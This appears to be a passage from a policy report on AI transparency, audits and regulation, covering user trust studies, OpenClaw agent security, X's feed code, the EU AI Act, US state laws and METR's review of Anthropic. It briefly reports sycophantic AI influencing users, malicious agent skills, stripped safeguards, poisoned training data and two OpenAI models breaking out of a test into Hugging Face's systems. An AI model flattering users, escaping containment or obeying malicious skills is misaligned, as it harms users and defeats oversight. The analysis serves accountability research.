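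The survey reached about 6,000 people, mostly through projects on GitHub, and 70% of those who described their main job wrote software frequently. Ordinary AI users may think differently. An experiment could test how the word "open" affects them by giving two groups the same assistant and telling only one group that it was open source. There seems to be no such published experiment, so it is hard to say how much trust the label creates.

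Users could also rely on a label from someone who has checked the system. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study, the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party. The interviewees could not agree on who that should be, and discussed companies, universities, governments and open-source tools.

### Does seeing a model's workings improve judgement?

A set of experiments suggests that it can do the opposite. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple statistical model. About 3,800 people took part across the experiments. Some saw how the model calculated each price, while others saw only its answer.

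Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good, and people who saw the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. The models were simple formulas, far easier to follow than a language model, so we shouldn't assume that people judge a system better when they can see more of it.

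Experts can have the same trouble. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of data scientists who used popular tools for explaining a model's predictions. The tools' charts often gave them a false sense of security, and they trusted the tools too much.

Researchers have to show people both right and wrong answers to find out whether an explanation helps. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which each participant judged four correct and four incorrect answers from an AI system. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept all eight, it has increased their trust without improving their judgement. If Northgate's assistant showed Leila its reasoning about the repayment fee, the bank would need a similar test before assuming that the reasoning protected her.

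### What different people need to know

Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build products with it and 56 who make or advise on policy. All three groups mainly wanted to know that a system was accurate and would protect their privacy. They differed more on whether they were getting the information they needed.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
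| Current transparency reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

Developers usually describe a system's training, tests and limits in documents called model cards and system cards. Most users had never heard of these documents, and those who knew of them found them less useful than builders did.

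Which information users find most useful also depends on the decision they are making. For a low-stakes question, 72% of users put sources among the three features they would find most helpful, and only 12% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for. When the question was about health, 44% chose that statement. Builders who had to pick a model for a product became more interested in details such as training data and independent audits. Northgate is in that position, so much of what an open developer publishes is more useful to it than to Leila.

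Respondents reported what they wanted and whether they believed it was available, so these figures don't show that they would use it well. Many also didn't know what was available: 121 of the 400 could not say whether the AI tool they used had been independently audited. The researchers recruited users and builders mostly through a paid survey site and policymakers largely through personal contacts, so the groups may not represent their professions or the public. Still, publishing more technical files would do little for people who want to know where an answer came from and when not to rely on it.

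### Do warnings and instructions help?

In a 2026 trial, people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that flattered them. They saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning about the system's flattery, or a warning about its possible effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that the notice did not significantly change what people thought of the system, while both warnings lowered trust slightly.

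The researchers measured effects with d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (average with the warning − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

For trust in the system's morals, d was −0.18 with the flattery warning and −0.16 with the other warning. For trust in its performance, d was −0.11 with either warning. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.18 means about 57% of people who saw the flattery warning trusted the system's morals less than the average person who saw no label, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

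The warnings had even less effect on whether the AI's advice swayed people, and people felt just as understood and cared for as before. So people can learn that a system flatters them, say they trust it a little less, and still be influenced by it. The trial covered one eight-turn conversation, and people may pay less attention to a label they see every day.

A course could do more than a label, because it could teach people what to look for and let them practise. To show that it works, a trial would have to test whether people reject more bad answers without rejecting more good ones, since a course that only made people suspicious of everything would lower their trust without helping them tell good answers from bad. The trial would also have to test them again months later.

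Zheng and colleagues write that people without technical training struggle to secure OpenClaw because they may not understand the risks, may not know what to do about them, and may lack the skill to do it. Explaining the risks in plain language addresses only the first problem, so the researchers wrote a guide with practical defences against seven kinds of risk.

Even good instructions leave a lot to go wrong. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of carrying out each of seven defences correctly, and one success does not make another more likely. The chance of getting all seven right is

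0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

so more than half of the users would leave at least one gap. To reduce the work, Zheng and colleagues also built a skill called Aegis4All that checks the user's settings and guides repairs. This may well help, but the user has to install another skill and trust its makers. Koi offers a protective skill too. Someone who has learned that fake security scanners exist needs a way to tell these apart from the fakes.

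### Is safety the user's job?

A company can sell a tool with dangerous settings, publish a guide that teaches users to change them, and blame those users when something goes wrong. Chang and colleagues complain that security in OpenClaw "is an option, but it is not built in". ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox (a closed-off area for running untrusted code) in August but left it off by default.

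Defaults matter because most safety advice reaches only some users. Suppose 100,000 people install an agent with its sandbox off. If a campaign persuades 30% of them to turn it on, 70,000 remain unprotected. If the sandbox is on by default and 30% turn it off, 30,000 are unprotected, and the maker doesn't have to teach anybody. Similarly, the ClawHub marketplace could ask skill publishers for proof of their identity, which users can't verify themselves.

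Safer rules have drawbacks. The OpenClaw project says some of its security fixes removed features from people who ran the agent safely on a single machine. In one month it also closed about 460 appeals from skill authors whose work its automatic checks had wrongly marked as suspicious. But these drawbacks are mostly inconveniences, and a stolen password can do a user far more harm.

However, makers cannot decide everything. OpenClaw's maintainers say they designed it for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access to tools. They can state this clearly and warn people who add a second user, but they don't know whom the owner trusts, which emails the owner would mind losing, or how much money the agent may safely spend.

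Users' accounts suggest these choices matter a great deal. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used an AI model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by OpenClaw users, recording what each person cared about and whether they got it. Among posts about how well the agent did its task, 67.7% described a need that it met, compared with 34.7% of posts about costs and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk.

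The last figure is not a failure rate, since people are more likely to write about a risk when something has worried them. The more useful finding is that posts tended to focus on the agent's operating conditions more than on other parts of it. These conditions included its price, its access to files and accounts, the records it kept, its rules for asking permission and its installation. Users had often settled these before the agent began a task. An agent can therefore do what someone asked and still use up their budget or open a file they never meant to share.

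This suggests that education should focus on the few decisions only the user can make, and reach people while they are setting up the agent. The maker should handle the rest with safe defaults, whether or not the law requires it. Suppose Leila wants OpenClaw to keep track of her loan. Its makers can safely limit which network connections it accepts, so she shouldn't need to know about them. But she has to decide whether to give it the password to her Northgate account or just a copy of her latest statement, and it would help her to know that a malicious skill could use whatever she gives OpenClaw.

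## Is seeing inside a system enough to hold its maker to account?

Safe defaults take work and may drive away some customers, so some makers will supply them only if they expect to be held to account for the harm that unsafe defaults cause. To hold a maker to account, someone has to get it to explain what it did, judge the explanation, and penalize the maker if the explanation is poor. Supporters of openness often hope that visibility alone will achieve most of this. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham expressed a similar hope in the 1790s when he wrote that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave".

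In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise this hope as it applies to software. They object to the reasoning that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to control. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which have counterparts in the recent history of AI.

### How disclosure can fail

People who see a fault may have no power to do anything about it. Outsiders exposed weak safeguards in GLM-5.3 and flaws in the Swiss voting system. The authorities could take the voting system out of use, but not GLM-5.3.

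Someone can also see a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford describe image-recognition software that mislabelled pictures of Black people. Its engineers had full access but still could not say exactly where the fault lay. Language models are larger and harder to understand. This is less of an obstacle than it was, because examiners now have better tools, including AI agents that can sometimes work out a hidden behaviour.

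A disclosure can be so large that it hides things. Some organisations deliberately release so many records that nobody finds the incriminating ones. A developer that publishes its training data may hide things the same way without meaning to, although anyone who knows what to look for can search the data with software.

Ananny and Crawford also warn that disclosure shows a changing system at only one moment. This applies to hosted services but not to a downloaded file of weights, which doesn't change. However, Northgate can still rewrite the system prompt it uses with its copy every week.

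Disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. But that audience doesn't have to include every user, because a security company such as Koi can check a whole marketplace and warn everyone else.

Some disclosure does harm. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to the public may start to act only on reasons the public can follow, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. For example, a safety tester who strongly suspects that a model is dangerous, but cannot yet show why, might leave the suspicion out of a report that outsiders will read.

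Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, but they deny that access is enough. They recommend examining the people, institutions and software together. In Leila's case, that would mean asking who told the assistant to mention the premium account, who reads complaints about it, and what the bank does when the assistant gives a wrong answer. These are good questions, but Ananny and Crawford do not explain how an outsider could get honest answers to them.

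### Proving that a maker followed its own rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

Seeing inside a system is not enough to hold its maker to account. Suppose a bank, Northgate, publishes the code it uses to decide who gets a loan, then refuses Leila's application. She probably can't read the code. An expert who reads it for her may find that it trains a model on past loans. In that case, the code shows how the bank produced its rule but not what the rule is. Even if the rule were public and simple, Leila would not know whether the bank had applied it to her.

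In an American lottery fraud, an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association put his own software on the system that drew the winning numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. Someone who had read only the official code would have found nothing wrong.

A bank can prove some things about a rule while keeping it secret, so it doesn't have to publish the code. It may have good reasons for secrecy, since applicants who knew the rule could adjust their answers to fit it, and the inputs include private data. Kroll and colleagues call their goal procedural regularity, meaning that the bank applies the same rule to everyone and fixed it before knowing whom it would affect. Northgate could demonstrate this in four steps.

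1. Before it takes applications, it publishes a commitment to the rule, which works like a sealed envelope. A simple version is c = H(rule, k), where H is a hash function and k is a long random key. Without k, outsiders cannot test guesses about the rule, and Northgate cannot later produce a different rule that fits c.
2. When Leila applies, Northgate also publishes commitments to her data and to its decision.
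3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the data in the second, gives the decision in the third.
4. If Leila sues, a court can order the bank to hand over the contents and the keys, and check them against the commitments.

If every customer's proof refers to the same c, the bank used one rule for all of them. The bank could also prove that a decision would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these tools to secret surveillance orders in the United States and reports that they are efficient enough for the whole federal court system.

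Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a proof like this does not show that the rule is fair. They add that a system must support such proofs from the start, because engineers can't easily add them later. A dishonest bank could also refuse to open the envelope. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority might then assume the worst and punish the bank, so the method still depends on an authority with that power.

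The method is better suited to loan decisions than to the assistant's conversation with Leila, because proving which model wrote a reply does not show that the reply is right.

Supporters of disclosure can also point out that a proof covers only what somebody thought to ask about. If a developer discloses nothing, regulators and the public must take its word for everything it has not proved, and they may not know what to ask. People who can inspect a system from the inside sometimes find things that nobody suspected.

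### What readers learned from X's code

This happened on 31 March 2023, when Twitter, renamed X that July, published much of the code that chooses posts for its main feed. Readers learned that the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts at a time, on average half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then predicted how the user would react to each post, and the system combined the predictions into a score:

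score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 369 × P(report) + …

P is the predicted probability of each reaction, so a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would earn 0.05 for the like and 0.27 for the reply. People who suspected that the feed rewarded arguments now had figures to discuss. The figures need careful reading because replies are rarer than likes, and the engineers had originally chosen the multipliers to make up for such differences.

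Readers also found labels that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Engineers said they used these labels only to collect statistics, and they soon removed them. Outsiders probably wouldn't have thought to demand proof that no such labels existed, so disclosure revealed something that Kroll and colleagues' methods would probably have missed.

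But readers could not check the engineers' explanation. The company had withheld the training data, the neural network's weights, the code for choosing adverts and some of the code for dealing with abuse. Readers also had no evidence that the website was running the published code, and the company rarely updated the public copy for most of the next two years.

In January 2026 xAI, which had bought X the year before, published the code of a new system in which a model based on its language model Grok did most of the ranking. The release was more up to date than the 2023 code and described the same kind of sum, but xAI left out the multipliers, so readers could learn less about what X rewarded. Even with the multipliers, readers could not have explained the model's predictions, because the model had learned from data how to make them.

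### What the European Commission wanted from X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million. It was the first such decision under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on the duties of online platforms, and it followed a two-year investigation, according to PBS News' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025).

The Commission found that X had breached the Digital Services Act in three ways. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation. X's public archive of adverts was also unreliable and not transparent enough. Finally, X hindered researchers' access to public data that they have a right to. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and that X's own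 procedure for providing it was full of obstacles.

The Commission punished X for obstructing people who wanted to see what happened on the platform, and none of these breaches concerned a failure to publish code. X had voluntarily published code showing how its system was meant to work. Suppose a fraudster opens an account in Northgate's name, buys a blue checkmark and posts warnings about frozen bank cards. Someone who has read the code can work out roughly how the system would score these posts. But to find out how many people saw them, or whether the fraudster also paid for adverts, a researcher needs the posts, the view counts and the advert archive.

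The Commission also had powers that readers of the code lacked. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about the recommendation system, although it could already read the published code. In its December decision it gave X 90 working days to fix the advert archive and researchers' access.

### When does the threat of exposure work?

A maker might behave well because it fears that somebody will expose it. Suppose it cares only about money and could gain G by cutting a corner. Let d be the chance that someone detects this, s the chance that someone then makes the maker pay, and C the amount it would pay. The threat works if

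d × s × C > G

For example, a developer could save €2 million by skipping some safety tests. If d is 10%, s is 50% and C is €30 million, the expected penalty is €1.5 million, so the developer gains by skipping the tests. If publishing more of its work doubled d to 20%, the expected penalty would rise to €3 million, and skipping the tests would lose money. But if nobody can impose a cost, s is zero, so the developer expects no penalty even if it is caught, however much it has published.

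Anyone could see that Google was late with the safety documents for its Gemini 2.5 model, and that Meta had failed to publish a technical report for Llama 4. Stanford University (2025) reports that British lawmakers questioned Google's delay, since the company had publicly promised such documents. The lawmakers could embarrass Google, which is a real penalty but probably a small one.

Heavy penalties also fail to deter a maker that thinks it won't be caught. Volkswagen risked enormous fines when it designed its engine software to cheat in emissions tests, presumably because it expected to get away with it. Researchers uncovered the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading the software.

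Publication should therefore work better against faults that outsiders can find easily, such as a false test score, than against the secretly poisoned training data that Zingg and colleagues describe.

Some people have nothing to lose from exposure. When Koi exposed malicious skills on ClawHub, the people who published them could open new accounts under other names. A company that sells to banks can lose business even if no regulator is involved, because customers like Northgate can ask awkward questions before signing a contract and go elsewhere if the answers are poor.

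### Publishing a model is different from reporting on it

A developer that publishes weights lets outsiders run their own tests, but they still need the developer to tell them which tests it ran before release, where the training data came from, who uses the model and what has gone wrong. A company can publish a model and report none of this, or report a great deal about a model it keeps closed.

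The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this kind of reporting by companies that make large general-purpose models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 are about the resources that went into the model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

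The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. That probably exaggerates the decline, because the researchers made many questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The five companies that published their weights averaged about 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight that did not. Without the top scorer in each group, the averages are about 39 and 30. Part of the difference is automatic, since one question is whether the weights are public, and a company that publishes them can hardly hide the model's size and design.

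Scores also vary widely among the open-weight companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. Writer, an American company that keeps its weights private, came second overall, behind IBM.

The next table gives the average share of points that each group earned on six topics, calculated from Wan and colleagues' scores.

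| Topic | IBM and AI21 Labs (open-weight) | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta (open-weight) | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 88% | 75% | 13% |
| How the developer obtained training data | 96% | 22% | 18% |
| Size, content and availability of the data | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Risks and tests for them | 80% | 13% | 28% |
| How people use the model | 50% | 0% | 28% |
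| Monitoring and incidents after release | 86% | 10% | 45% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored well on basic facts about their models. On risks, use and incidents they scored worse than the average closed developer, even though that average includes xAI and Midjourney, which scored only 14 points each overall. Developers of downloadable models can't see what happens on other people's machines, but this only partly excuses the low scores, because companies could generally earn a point by stating that they lacked some information and naming who had it. IBM earned most of the points for usage data partly by explaining what it did not know.

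These reports could be useful to Northgate. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so the bank should treat all their advertised scores with some caution.

The index scores companies on what they disclose, so a company can earn a point for clearly describing a bad practice. It also relies heavily on statements that outsiders can't verify. Because it covers only companies, it leaves out non-profit developers such as Ai2, so it doesn't show how much reporting accompanies the most open models.

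### Open-washing and power

Open-washing means claiming more openness than a release provides, so a company that publishes weights and calls them open weights is not open-washing, even if it reports nothing else. In their workshop report on openness in AI, Smith and colleagues describe open-washing as a way to influence regulators and policymakers as well as customers. They cite Meta's Llama 2, which had public weights but did not qualify as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. They also mention DeepSeek's R1, which one grading scheme placed in its lowest class of openness because the training data was missing.

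The technology researchers David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that even real openness does not necessarily spread power. People who download a model can study, reuse and build on it, but only a few companies can afford the computers, data and staff to make a leading model from scratch. Openness may even strengthen these companies, because outsiders improve their products for free and learn to work with their tools.

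Smith and colleagues, including Widder, give PyTorch as an example. Many AI researchers build their models with this free programming library, which gives its owner influence over how the field works. The example is weaker now because Meta, which created PyTorch, handed it over to a foundation in 2022.

In some cases, open tools have also given power to people who had little. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them, so those communities kept control partly by limiting what others could take.

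Northgate gains some power too, since it can keep its copy of a model or switch to a rival's. But the bank cannot make the developer reveal its training data or its safety tests. Leila has even less power, because the bank chooses the model and she can only change banks.

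## What do laws and audits add, and where do they fall short?

Northgate cannot make its model's developer reveal the safety tests it ran, but a regulator may be able to. Publishing weights gives outsiders something to examine, but it doesn't require anyone to test the model before release, report an accident, compensate a victim or pay a fine. Laws can impose these duties and specify who has them.

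In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's computers. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese-language report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Such posts contain only what the company chooses to disclose. When the law requires a report, the company must give a regulator specific facts by a deadline, and leaving them out is illegal.

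Rules can also stop a company's staff from assuming that somebody else is dealing with a risk. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires developers of the riskiest models to decide who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work on it, and who provides assurance, and to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

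### How the EU treats open-source models

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model Northgate downloaded, and another for systems that companies build with them. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the basic duties of a model's provider, usually its developer, and exempts providers of open-source models from two of them. A separate article exempts these providers from having to appoint a representative in the EU.

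| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
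| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify as open source, a model needs a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider also may not charge for the model, and the licence may not forbid commercial use or exclude very large companies. Meta's Llama licence fails this test because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The guidelines are not binding, but Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* notes that they will guide enforcement.

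None of these conditions requires the provider to publish the training data. The French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist because it doesn't guarantee that anyone can see the data or reproduce the model. An open-weight model with a suitable licence can therefore count as open source under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The exemption disappears if a model presents a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common estimate is

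operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 400 billion weights on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, so its developer must test it for serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are free to download. Under the Act's *Recital 104*, being transparent and open source is not enough to excuse a model's provider from the Act's obligations if the model poses a systemic risk.

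Regulators could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on others' models. Northgate could use the last channel if a provider refused to supply documentation the Act requires.

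### Is the exemption justified?

EU legislators favoured open models partly for economic reasons. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, quotes their view that open-source software and data can help research and bring "significant growth opportunities". While Parliament was drafting the law, Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* argued that identical rules for all models could stifle small projects. The company stood to gain because it published open models itself, but its argument was reasonable. A few volunteers who release a small model may have no lawyer and no income from the model to pay for one. A regulator can also check how many weights the model has by looking at the file.

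The documentation covers much that nobody can see in the weights file, including where the training data came from, how the developer selected it, and how the developer looked for bias and unsuitable sources. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish weights, but they disclosed little about their data when researchers scored them for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The public summary of training data provides some of this information, but developers don't have to include much about how they filtered the data or checked it for bias.

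Excusing developers from describing what they have already published makes more sense than excusing them from describing data they keep secret. Legislators could have limited the data part of the exemption to developers who publish their data. The exemption does less harm because the most powerful models don't qualify, but a bank or hospital may well choose a model below the systemic-risk threshold, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

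### Three state laws in America

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

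New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. In California and New York, a developer can meet its basic duties without such an audit.

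California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue figure. A company with annual revenue of $400 million could therefore publish an extremely capable model without having to write the framework that SB 53 requires of larger developers.

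The deadlines also help less when the weights are public. The 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, and an open-weight developer cannot see how people use its model. It may not learn of an attack until a victim or journalist finds out which model the attacker used.

SB 53 does not cover most people who modify a model. Somebody who adapts another company's model counts as a frontier developer only if the adaptation itself takes more than 10^26 operations, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. If the fraudster who targets another bank's customers published his altered model, SB 53 would not require him to test it or report on it, though he would still be breaking fraud laws.

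### How much does an auditor get to see?

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an audit can only be as good as the auditor's access, and they distinguished several levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Who has it for an open-weight model | Who has it for a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Anyone | Any customer |
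| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Anyone | Customers, if the developer allows it |
| White-box | Examine the weights and activations, and retrain the model | Anyone | Auditors whom the developer lets in |
| Outside-the-box | Read internal documents, training data and test results, and question staff | Auditors whom the developer lets in, unless it publishes these too | Auditors whom the developer lets in |

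An auditor with only black-box access may miss a rare failure and usually cannot tell why a model behaves as it does. With white-box access, the auditor can search for harmful inputs more efficiently and can retrain the model to test whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. To guard against theft of the weights, Casper, Ezell and colleagues proposed that auditors work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights.

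Later experiments such as AuditBench showed that white-box tools don't always work better than asking the model good questions. This weakens the case for any particular white-box tool, but an auditor with white-box access can also use black-box tools.

Open weights do least to provide outside-the-box access. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 and attack it, but they could not read Z.ai's internal messages about whether two weeks were enough to strengthen its safeguards. A closed developer can let an auditor read such messages, and in 2026 at least one began to allow something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, now have "employee-like access".

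### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company and its regulators may have less time to notice a danger when the company's models help build their successors. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

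They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders could not have worked this out from Anthropic's products, because the data included scores for unreleased models. METR also found a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than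 too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

No release of weights would have revealed this. METR needed the private report but not the models, and it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased ones.

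### What readers have to take on trust

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication. The missing evidence includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving and details of what might slow its progress. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed these details because they could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that something had been removed and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

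Readers can still examine the published calculations. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

METR's main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects uncertainty about the models' scores but not about the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave answers from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's conclusion of "about twice" therefore depends partly on evidence that readers cannot see, so they have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

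The writer Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. Committee members could then check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's methods. A regulator with similar powers could do the same if it had staff who understood the evidence.

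Anthropic also controlled part of the scope. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The company could also refuse individual requests for information. An auditor who works by invitation can report such refusals but cannot overrule them.

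### Are the auditors independent?

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access to models. One member of the assessment team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all this and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

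METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise companies. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. But a less scrupulous evaluator might keep quiet about such problems so that companies would invite it back.

A developer that may choose its own auditor can also look for an easy one. Suppose there are five auditors, and each has a 30% chance of approving a certain unsafe model. If an authority picks one at random, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can try all five in private and publish the best result, the chance is

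1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it. Those criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. An outside body could license auditors, assign them to companies, and require developers to disclose every audit they begin. Such rules would strengthen Illinois's annual audit requirement, because even a compulsory audit provides little assurance if the company can pick a friendly auditor.

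### Rules that companies write for themselves

An auditor also needs a standard to check the company against. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR never meant to claim it had audited anything. METR's 2026 assessment doesn't fit the usual meaning of an audit, since it estimated a rate of progress instead of testing whether Anthropic had met a standard.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that no such standard exists for the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she complains that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the investigators. METR's assessment shows how hard such transparency is to achieve when a company controls the evidence.

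State laws leave much of the standard to developers, who write their own safety frameworks. One company might promise to test every model for hacking ability and then skip a test, while another promises only to "consider relevant risks" and does so in a half-hour meeting. An auditor who compares each company with its own framework will fault the first and pass the second, although the first may be much safer.

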